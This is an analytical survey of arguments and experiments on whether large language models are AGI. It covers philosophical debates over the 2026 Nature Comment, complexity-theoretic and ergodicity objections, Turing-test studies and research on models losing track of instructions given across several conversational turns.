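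John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected that early success had not misled everyone. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) recalled that his programme for giving computers common sense had looked hard when he proposed it in 1958, so he had always thought AI would probably be a difficult scientific problem. A person can call a system a step toward general intelligence and still expect the rest to take a long time, so the fallacy lies in being confident of quick success rather than in using the word "step".

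The comparison with the moon also relies on knowledge we lack about AI. The monkey looks foolish because everyone knows how far away the moon is and that trees stop well short of it. No one knows how far today's systems are from AGI, or whether their methods have a comparable limit. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus showed that early success does not prove that further success will follow. A critic needs a separate argument about the method to show that it won't.

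In 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres, lower than a monkey could climb in many trees. It was nonetheless a step toward the moon, because it burned liquid fuel with oxygen and pushed itself upward by expelling the exhaust. The rockets that carried astronauts to the moon in 1969 worked on the same principle.

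## Theoretical arguments for and against

Some researchers have used argument, rather than new measurements, to try to settle whether language models are AGI or could ever lead to it. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* Comment that language models already are AGI. The four work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics at the University of California San Diego.

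### The argument from behaviour

Erika Johnson summarised the Comment for the university, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes parts of it. The reasoning has four steps:

1. General intelligence means enough breadth (ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance within them). Nobody can say exactly how much is enough, but there are clear cases. People have it and a pocket calculator does not.
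2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of working or superhuman ability. No individual person is perfect or can do everything.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test decides the matter, but evidence accumulates.
4. We should apply the same standard to machines, and today's language models meet it.

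Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. This is the level of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text exchange. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that the best models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers, and note that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

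The third step is what philosophers call an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that would best account for what we observe. If a stranger gives a good answer to an unexpected question about contract law, the most likely explanation is that the stranger understands the subject.

The first step assumes that people have general intelligence. Alison Gopnik and Yann LeCun's group deny this, and Chen and colleagues set the denial aside as too far from most discussion of AI. *Turing cycles*, a reply on a philosopher's blog, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities". It therefore answers the Comment's question yes in one sense and no in another. If human-level intelligence is such a collection, the argument could still show that language models have many of the same abilities, but there would be no single quality for them to share with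 people.

### Bodies, goals and mistakes

Much of the Comment answers objections, and its critics think several of the answers are too quick. One objection is that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not suffer when he had to communicate through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that the Comment defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. If controlling one's movements is such a task, the alien may be intelligent without meeting the definition. Will Conner added that the serious worry is about adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. This worry applies less to interactive systems than to a program that only answers questions, because an agent that clicks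 a button, gets an error message and tries something else does receive such feedback.

Another objection is that language models do not start projects of their own. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked, and say it would be intelligent even though it never set itself a goal. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* objected that *general* intelligence includes coping with situations in which nobody has said what the goal is. If the user has to decide what is worth doing, the user supplies the generality. Another commenter replied that reasoning models already set subgoals and return to earlier ones when they reach a dead end, and that companies avoid more independent systems because they would be unpredictable. Choosing subgoals is a lesser ability than choosing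 final goals, but an employee who pursues an employer's goals is no less intelligent for it, provided the employee could choose others if necessary. The Oracle example does not show whether a language model could choose its own goals.

Critics also say that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things work. According to Chen and colleagues, a system needs only to be able to say what would happen if circumstances were different to have one. A system that can tell you what happens to a glass pushed off a table onto a mattress would have at least a small world model. Ali Hasan objected on Daily Nous that this does not address John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese gives fluent Chinese answers by following a rulebook. Chen and colleagues are again judging the system by its answers, so their reply will not persuade anyone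 who doubts that answers are enough.

Evidence from inside a network would be more independent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) discusses a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. The network formed its own internal representation of the board. Another study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict legal moves.

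The legal philosopher Brian Leiter wrote on his blog, Leiter Reports, that language models decide court cases more like law students than like judges. He explained that judges often leave their real reasons, such as views on economic policy, out of their written opinions, so those reasons are missing from the text used to train a model. Another participant asked whether this showed a lack of intelligence or only ignorance. It looks more like ignorance, since a clever person who had read only published opinions would make the same mistake. It may still be hard to fix if much of what people know is never written down.

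Language models also "hallucinate", or confidently state falsehoods. Chen and colleagues answer that people have false memories and biases too. Elisa Freschi replied on Daily Nous that the two kinds of error differ because a model's errors come from picking the wrong statistical association, so it can go wrong in ways no person would. A second commenter noted that a philosophy professor can say roughly which questions are outside their expertise, and that one could compare this with the mistakes the professor actually makes. The commenter thought a language model's errors were completely unpredictable. Researchers can measure how predictable a model's errors are, and this matters under the Levels of AGI definition, which counts knowing when to ask for help among a general system's abilities.

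Critics point out that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a single year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but by Chollet's measure, learning efficiency, the one who took a single year is probably more intelligent, if both started with the same knowledge and practised equally hard. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that intelligence is a matter of what a system can do now, which is one of the main points in dispute.

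### Whether it matters how a system was made

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour. On Daily Nous, he described a look-up table, like Ned Block's, that would give sensible replies but that, he wrote, nobody would call intelligent. No one could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 conversations 100 tokens long, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin says the table's size does not matter, because the example shows that good behaviour does not guarantee intelligence.

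Maudlin is right that behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, but an inference to the best explanation does not require a guarantee. It requires only that intelligence explain the behaviour better than the alternatives do, and a lookup table that could not exist is not a serious alternative. Maudlin's other argument is more damaging. He says that when we judge whether another person is intelligent, we already know that they have a human brain and are not secretly using a phone. This knowledge is evidence, and ignoring it would be bad reasoning. Likewise, a glance is enough to recognise fruit in a grocer's shop, but not if you know that it might be a convincing fake.

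Passing an exam can be much weaker evidence of understanding for a program than for a person. If 90% of people who understand contract law would pass a certain exam, and only 1% of those who don't would, a pass multiplies the odds that a stranger understands the subject by 90. But if programs have studied thousands of similar exams, and half of those that understand nothing would still pass, a pass would only double the odds that a program understands the subject, even if every program that did would pass. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig support the Comment's conclusion in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, but they concede that developers often tune a model narrowly to the questions on an exam, which makes a pass weaker evidence about the model than it would be about a person.

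Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular for engineers to build language models to produce the signs by which we recognise thought and then treat those signs as proof of it. This is a good reason to distrust fluent conversation as evidence of thought. The argument is weaker when success does not depend on an observer's impression. Salvaggio grants that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

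So the background evidence weakens the inference but doesn't rule it out, and how much depends on the task. Passing an exam that resembles the training data is poor evidence, while solving a previously unsolved problem is much better evidence. One participant in Leiter Reports thought that language models could only interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have seen, and saw no evidence that they could produce original proofs. Another replied that the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the examples doesn't hold in practice, because with thousands of variables almost every new input lies outside the region that the examples enclose. OpenAI's later proof on the Navier–Stokes problem is original by any ordinary standard.

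Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, went further than Maudlin. The Comment treats people and language models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs, but Vannacci thinks only the human mind is one, because nobody fully understands how it works. Engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. In Vannacci's view, this principle already explains what the models do without reference to intelligence, and establishing AGI would require showing that the known mechanism alone could not account for a system's behaviour.

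No machine could pass that test, because a machine's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. The test would therefore rule out AGI, which Vannacci says is not impossible in principle. Oddly, the test would also mean that if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, we would lose our reason for calling each other intelligent. Behaviour can have both a mechanistic explanation and an explanation in terms of intelligence, just as a calculator is adding even though its circuits explain what it does.

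The mechanism is also less well known than the letter suggests. Token prediction describes the goal of pre-training, not what the network learned in order to achieve it. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who found massive complexity behind a model's responses even in simple contexts. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful." If Vannacci's objection is that the models might be doing something quite unlike thinking, researchers would have to study how the models work internally to find out.

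### Language and reasoning

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave a different reason for saying that AGI had arrived. They argued that the leading models of 2023 were already general in the topics they covered, the tasks they attempted, the languages they used and the kinds of data they handled, such as text and images. They put most weight on a fifth kind of generality, instructability, which means that a person can describe a new task in words, perhaps with a few examples, and the model attempts it without further training. Such a model can attempt any task someone can describe, whereas earlier systems did only what their engineers had foreseen. One of their example tasks was to find "equiantonyms", which they defined as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters.

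They compared these models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable computer from 1945 that we call the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it to do many different things. The comparison works for breadth, but it does not answer Morris and colleagues' objection about reliability, because a working computer with enough time and memory will run any program correctly. Their claim also covers only information tasks that people can pose and answer in language and whose results someone can measure, which excludes plumbing and perhaps the judges' unwritten reasons.

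Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, compared the essay to a long line of premature announcements and recalled that Marvin Minsky apparently expected in the 1960s to solve computer vision in a summer. Agüera y Arcas has since taken a stronger position. According to an introduction to an interview by the Poggio Lab, his 2025 book holds that intelligence is prediction, whatever it runs on, and that language models are really intelligent. Under that definition, a machine trained to predict text has some intelligence, and the remaining question is how much.

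Evidence from brain injury suggests that skill with language and skill at reasoning are separate. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023) distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is using language to understand and do things in the world. In people, the two depend on different brain mechanisms. *Large Language Models* (2023) describes their example of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Some people with aphasia can barely form a sentence but can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what someone else is thinking. Mahowald and colleagues found language models surprisingly good at formal competence but uneven at functional competence. They were writing before GPT-4 was released, so their assessment of the models is old, but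 the distinction does not depend on that assessment.

The medical evidence on whether reasoning depends on language is mixed. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) report that patients with worse language tend to do worse on complex reasoning tests. These included the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which patients have to discover a hidden sorting rule, and Raven's Matrices, a set of visual patterns with a piece missing. This could be because people use inner speech to reason, or because large strokes tend to damage neighbouring areas as well as language areas. A review, *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, distinguishes the non-verbal tasks that aphasia clearly impairs from those it affects less. It cites the neurologist Henry Head, who thought that patients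 coped when simple perception was enough and failed when they needed an intermediate symbol.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that language and reasoning may not have developed independently, even if they use different mechanisms in adults. A child might need language to learn to reason but later reason without it. The evidence from aphasia therefore shows only that people's grammar, good or impaired, is no proof of how well they reason. It can't show that a machine trained on language will fail to learn reasoning, because text contains arguments and calculations as well as grammar. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) asks whether the two abilities are also separate inside language models. It suggests that if they are not, developers may need new designs or training methods to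 separate them.

### The intractability proof

Other researchers argue that the approach cannot succeed. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning possible in principle but not in any practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free records of human behaviour as necessary and use any learning method, including those not yet invented.

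Each record pairs a situation *s* with something that a person did in it, and the records come from a probability distribution *D*. The engineer must find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ contains those that a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* measures the length of description the situations need. The left side is the chance that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the chance of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above that. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. For example, if 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better.

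To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues link it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, efficient program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. If the engineer had a learning method that worked, anyone could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat a coin toss, the first case would hold, and if repeated attempts failed, the second would. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so an efficient solution would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the engineer's method cannot exist, and that any AI systems built in the near future are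 at best "decoys".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. *D* first stands for the way people behave, but in the step that uses Perfect-vs-Chance, it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. That includes labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, whose output is designed to look patternless. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on hash functions. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of those that can't be learned.

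Guerzhoy makes the same point by replacing "AGI" throughout the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics is unchanged, so the proof would show that this task is intractable too, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also show that telling bright images from dark ones is intractable, although a few lines of code can do it.

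One possible repair to the proof is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts this because human working memory is small, and people do long calculations on paper, where the intermediate steps could become part of the data and make learning easier. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has, and to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks succeeded partly because their design suited the structure of natural images, and some other design might suit human behaviour.

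The objection defeats the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy adds that the objection doesn't prove the opposite, since nobody has shown that human behaviour is regular enough to learn. Language models predict what people write far better than chance, which is some evidence that written behaviour is regular enough. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that such performance cannot scale up to human cognition, but they based that claim on the theorem the proof was meant to establish.

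### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have argued since 2022 that AGI is mathematically impossible. They restated the case in October 2026, a month after the release of GPT-6 Astra. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Such systems evolve, never settle into equilibrium and depend on context, so mathematics can describe them only partly and for limited purposes. On this view, a computer can't reproduce what such a system does, however fast it is, because it can only run mathematical models.

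The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They use a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But the wealth of a player who wins and loses equally often shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, because a few have won enormous amounts, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

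Machine learning assumes that the data a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this assumption because it is not ergodic, so a model's past performance doesn't guarantee that it will work in new situations.

The step from "no guarantee" to "impossible" is doubtful, because people have no guarantee either. They also learn from a limited past and act in a changing world, and Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond well to such processes without preparation and that this ability is what we call intelligence. If brains can do it, the world must have enough regularity for a finite system to exploit. The argument also confuses non-ergodicity with changing rules. The rules of Peters' gamble never change, yet the gamble is not ergodic. Finally, an AGI only has to do the tasks, and it might do them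 without reproducing everything a human organism does.

Supporters of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to actions, a network could represent it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but not that training on finite data will find it. They add that the theorem applies to a fixed function over a fixed range, whereas people deal with new kinds of situations.

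Their point about training is correct, and it also counts against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that a network can *learn* to approximate any function a computer can compute, given examples. In practice, a network can't learn a hash function from examples. So the theorem doesn't establish that AGI is possible with these methods. It does remove one reason for thinking AGI impossible, that neural networks are too simple to represent intelligent behaviour, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that simplicity is not the obstacle.

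Landgrebe and Smith respond similarly to an argument from physics. The physicist David Deutsch conjectured that a suitable computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include the brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the conjecture is unproven and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. This is a fair reply to anyone who plans to copy a brain particle by particle, but developers of language models don't plan to do that.

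Landgrebe and Smith also list flaws in popular AI tests, such as questions that leaked into the training data. They concede that these flaws weaken the evidence for general intelligence but don't show that machines can never have it. They predict that machines will fail continually renewed tests with held-out data, because machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training. Astra's high scores on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 count against the strong form of this prediction.

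### Generality relative to a set of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning unless four things are specified: a family of tasks, a probability distribution μ that gives how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. His definition of AGI lists nine requirements, all relative to these four things. They include breadth, adapting to a task after limited practice, benefiting from experience on other tasks, and knowing how likely one is to succeed.

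His first theorem is that a system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the system does well with one containing only a task it does badly. This is valid but shows little, because it is equally true of people. A surgeon would count as generally intelligent if the only task were an operation she performs well, but not if it were a crossword in a language she doesn't know. Most people who use the term have a broad and realistic set of tasks in mind, and the theorem doesn't show that the verdict would change between two such sets.

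In another theorem, Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can stop a system from being AGI. He starts with μ and moves a share η of the probability onto a task the system fails, so the system then fails at least that share of the time. But it stops being AGI only if its failures exceed the rate the definition tolerates, so the proof requires η to be larger than that rate. If the definition allows 5% failures and the system never fails under μ, more than 5% of its work must shift to tasks it can't do. A tiny change could disqualify only a system that barely qualified. Under the same 5% limit, a system that already failed 4% of the time would stop being AGI after a shift of just over 1%.

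Majumdar's proof of a related theorem, that no system can be universally robust, contains a mistake. He assumes that some disturbance hurts performance on a set of tasks with more than zero probability, and concludes that the system fails the robustness requirement. That follows only if the requirement allows no failures. If it allows failures on 5% of tasks and the disturbance affects 1%, the system still meets it.

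Majumdar's last main result is that no computer program can correctly decide from the code of every system whether it is AGI. He derives this from Rice's theorem, which rules out such a program for every non-trivial property of what programs do. The result doesn't imply that AGI cannot exist, or that nobody could recognise a particular case. Programmers prove that particular programs are correct, even though no program can find every bug in every piece of software. Testing also remains possible once the task distribution μ is fixed. An examiner who draws 300 tasks at random from μ and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

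Majumdar infers that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors", and that a system cannot improve itself by a process that depends on certifying its own generality. The first conclusion applies only to forecasters who don't say which tasks they mean. The question "By what year will software do half of all office work as cheaply as people?" specifies most of what he asks for. The second conclusion rules out little self-improvement, since a system could keep whichever changes raised its measured performance without certifying anything. His framework is most useful as a checklist, and Chen and colleagues do poorly on it because they never say how often each kind of task should count.

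### A collection of skills

To exclude a "bag of independent skills", Majumdar requires that experience on some tasks help with others. The dispute over whether such a bag could count as general intelligence began with claims about emergence. As researchers trained larger language models, some abilities seemed to appear suddenly, which many writers called emergence. A model with 6 billion adjustable numbers got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Other writers showed that some of these jumps are smooth improvements if the scoring gives partial credit, for example for getting some of the digits right.

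Krakauer and colleagues think sudden improvement is the wrong test for emergence. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a simpler description becomes possible. For example, physicists can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without following each molecule. A language model would show emergence if it had formed and used simplified internal concepts of this kind. Test scores alone are not enough to determine this.

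Krakauer and colleagues separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities but can't detect that two of its methods are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. The inverse square law, which describes how an effect weakens with distance, works for gravity, electric charge and sound, and a physicist who understands it in one field can apply it in another. They describe intelligence in this sense as doing "more with less", and believe that language models do "more with more", adding capabilities by absorbing more data. They also cite an experiment in which people and monkeys learned associations between symbols. Both could learn by long trial and error, but people could also learn in minutes from a spoken explanation, and their brain activity reorganised in the same way. They say that nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. Models do follow new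 instructions at once, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig stressed, but whether their internal workings reorganise in a comparable way is a separate question.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that by this standard most human thinking would not be intelligent either. In a classic set of experiments, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would also harm healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some people had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When the story was part of a memory task and nobody hinted that it was relevant, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. When the experimenters told people to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in another.

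Human experts are also narrow. Kilov cites studies in which neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart conditions, and radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a picture book. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, better players found it harder to adapt. Kilov argues that much of what looks like flexible expertise is a huge stock of separate routines. If we call such experts intelligent, then to be consistent we must say the same of an artificial "archipelago of experts", a system of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles.

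The studies show that people transfer ideas less easily than Krakauer and colleagues imply, but the consistency argument still has a gap. We call a neurologist generally intelligent because the same person can also follow a recipe, settle a quarrel, learn a card game and, after some years of training, become a cardiologist, not because of their skill in neurology. The tumour experiment also supports calling people generally intelligent, since most people could use the analogy once someone had pointed it out.

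A collection of separate, specialized modules could meet a definition of artificial general intelligence that counts only present performance, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, if it covered enough skills. Under Chollet's definition, the number of skills matters much less than how the system acquires new ones. People acquire new skills themselves, with practice and some teaching. If a modular system could gain a skill only when its developers collected data and trained another module, much of the general intelligence would belong to the developers.

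## Experiments with people in conversation and joint work

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed the best-known experiment on machine intelligence, the imitation game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the person. Turing offered the game as a practical substitute for the question "can machines think?" According to *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), he thought that interrogators who could not tell the witnesses apart would have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He guessed that they might ask about mathematics, chess or poetry, so a machine would need broad competence to pass.

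### Language models in the imitation game

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game at the University of California San Diego and first released their results in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two conversations side by side and had five minutes to decide which witness was human. Several earlier studies had used a single witness. With two witnesses, the interrogator can compare a machine directly with a person and knows that exactly one is a machine.

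Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the short one, they told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also tested ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The table gives the share of the 1,023 games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

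| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators can't tell a machine from a person, they should judge it to be the human about half the time. They would also do so if they were bored and guessing, so the experiment included ELIZA, a weak chatbot, as a check. Interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human only 23% of the time, which shows that most were paying enough attention to recognize it as a machine.

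GPT-4.5's 73% is too far from 50% to be guesswork, so the interrogators were detecting some difference between GPT-4.5 and real people and drawing the wrong conclusion. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit that idea better than a real person does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also received instructions to play a 19-year-old who uses slang.

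### What the judges relied on

Interrogators seldom asked the kind of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or personal experience in 50%, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation, and some said only that they could tell.

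Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Asking about human experiences helped least, perhaps because models are trained on a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

Interrogators also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it did *not* know something. This is a problem for treating the game as a test of intelligence. A system that answered every question about chess and contract law correctly would be identified as a machine, so a very capable model has to hide much of what it can do. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Bergen concluded, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that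 the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. The *Nature* Comment that declared language models to be AGI put the Turing test in its lowest tier of evidence, and the interrogators' behaviour supports that choice.

Another weakness is that people wrote the persona. Without it, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games, even though its prompt explained the game and its task. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train the persona into a model instead of writing it in a prompt. This is a good defence of the claim that these systems pass, but it does little to show generality, because someone else still had to work out which character would be convincing.

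In Finland, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same account of the game that the human players got and asked it to write its own role prompt (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. They had predicted that the model would fail, because training data contain relatively little Finnish and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In 36 games, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

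This is some evidence that a newer model can devise a convincing persona without help. But "passing" here means that the judges' accuracy did not differ reliably from chance, and small experiments often fail to detect real differences. With 17 correct verdicts out of 33, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 69%. The judges were also wrong more often than right when they went by language, especially colloquial Finnish. They did better when they asked about personal memories and tastes, or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

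### Longer and stricter games

A common complaint about the test is that five minutes is too short. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 new participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes, which nearly tripled the number of messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Even with the extra time, GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

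In other experiments, interrogators identified the machine far more often. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) summarises a three-party game with no time limit in which they identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, and another test in which they identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten WhatsApp conversations. The extra time may not explain the higher rates, because these models were older than GPT-4.5 and the prompts were different.

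Rahimov and colleagues also compared a simple version of the test with a stricter one. In the simple version, a participant chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the stricter version, the participant had to pass a short quiz on the rules, then had five minutes with a person and a machine at once. Both the participant and the human witness earned a bonus if the participant answered correctly. Correct identifications of a model with a human-like persona rose from 44% in the simple version to 71% in the stricter one. The improvement is hard to interpret because several conditions changed together, and guessing affects the two scores differently. The partner in the simple version was always a machine, so participants who tended to assume they were talking to a person would score badly however observant they were. The model was also tiny, with about a billion parameters compared with 405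 billion in Jones and Bergen's Llama. The experiment makes a reasonable case for paying judges to try harder, but it doesn't show whether paid judges would identify GPT-5.

Passing as human may be harder for AI systems in group conversation. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and several AI agents talked together, and the human judges told them apart with 72% accuracy. But the agents' messages were more than three times as long as the people's, which is an easy clue to spot and probably easy to remove.

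None of these experiments used judges chosen for their skill at spotting AI. Segersven and Henttonen mention the nearest case, a game among rock climbers in which the model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A generally intelligent, well-read person who had never climbed might have failed in the same way.

### When the task arrives in pieces

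Small talk requires little memory for detail, since almost any friendly reply will do. Work requires more, because people often begin with a vague request and add requirements as they think of them, and the system has to combine everything they have said.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models could do this. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, captions for tables and summaries of documents, and split each one into pieces called shards. In one arithmetic problem, a boy wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model given all of this at once can calculate that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before the boy is ready, and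 the last mentions the melting. A model that calculates an answer before the last shard will get three hours, and must then revise it to account for the melting.

Laban and colleagues ran 15 models through more than 200,000 simulated conversations. In the split version, another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, by an average of 39%. The models had an advantage in the split version, because they could often try several times and the conversation ended as soon as they gave a correct answer.

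When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop. Splitting an instruction into just two turns caused trouble for the two models they checked.

To find out what kind of loss this was, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and scored every run from 0 to 100. They defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of these scores, roughly its score on a good run, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A model whose runs on one instruction mostly score between 40 and 90, for example, has an aptitude of about 90 and an unreliability of about 50. Moving from one message to several reduced aptitude by 16% and increased unreliability by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but their success on any given run depended much more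 on chance.

The transcripts suggest that this happened because the models proposed full solutions before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then stuck to their earlier answers. The two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

Repeating the requirements only partly helped. On the four tasks where the researchers tried this, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instruction, 59.1 when the instruction came in pieces, and 76.6 when the simulated user also restated everything in a final message. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the same information as a list in a single message, so the difference of about 14 points must come from the earlier conversation still in the context window, including the model's own mistakes.

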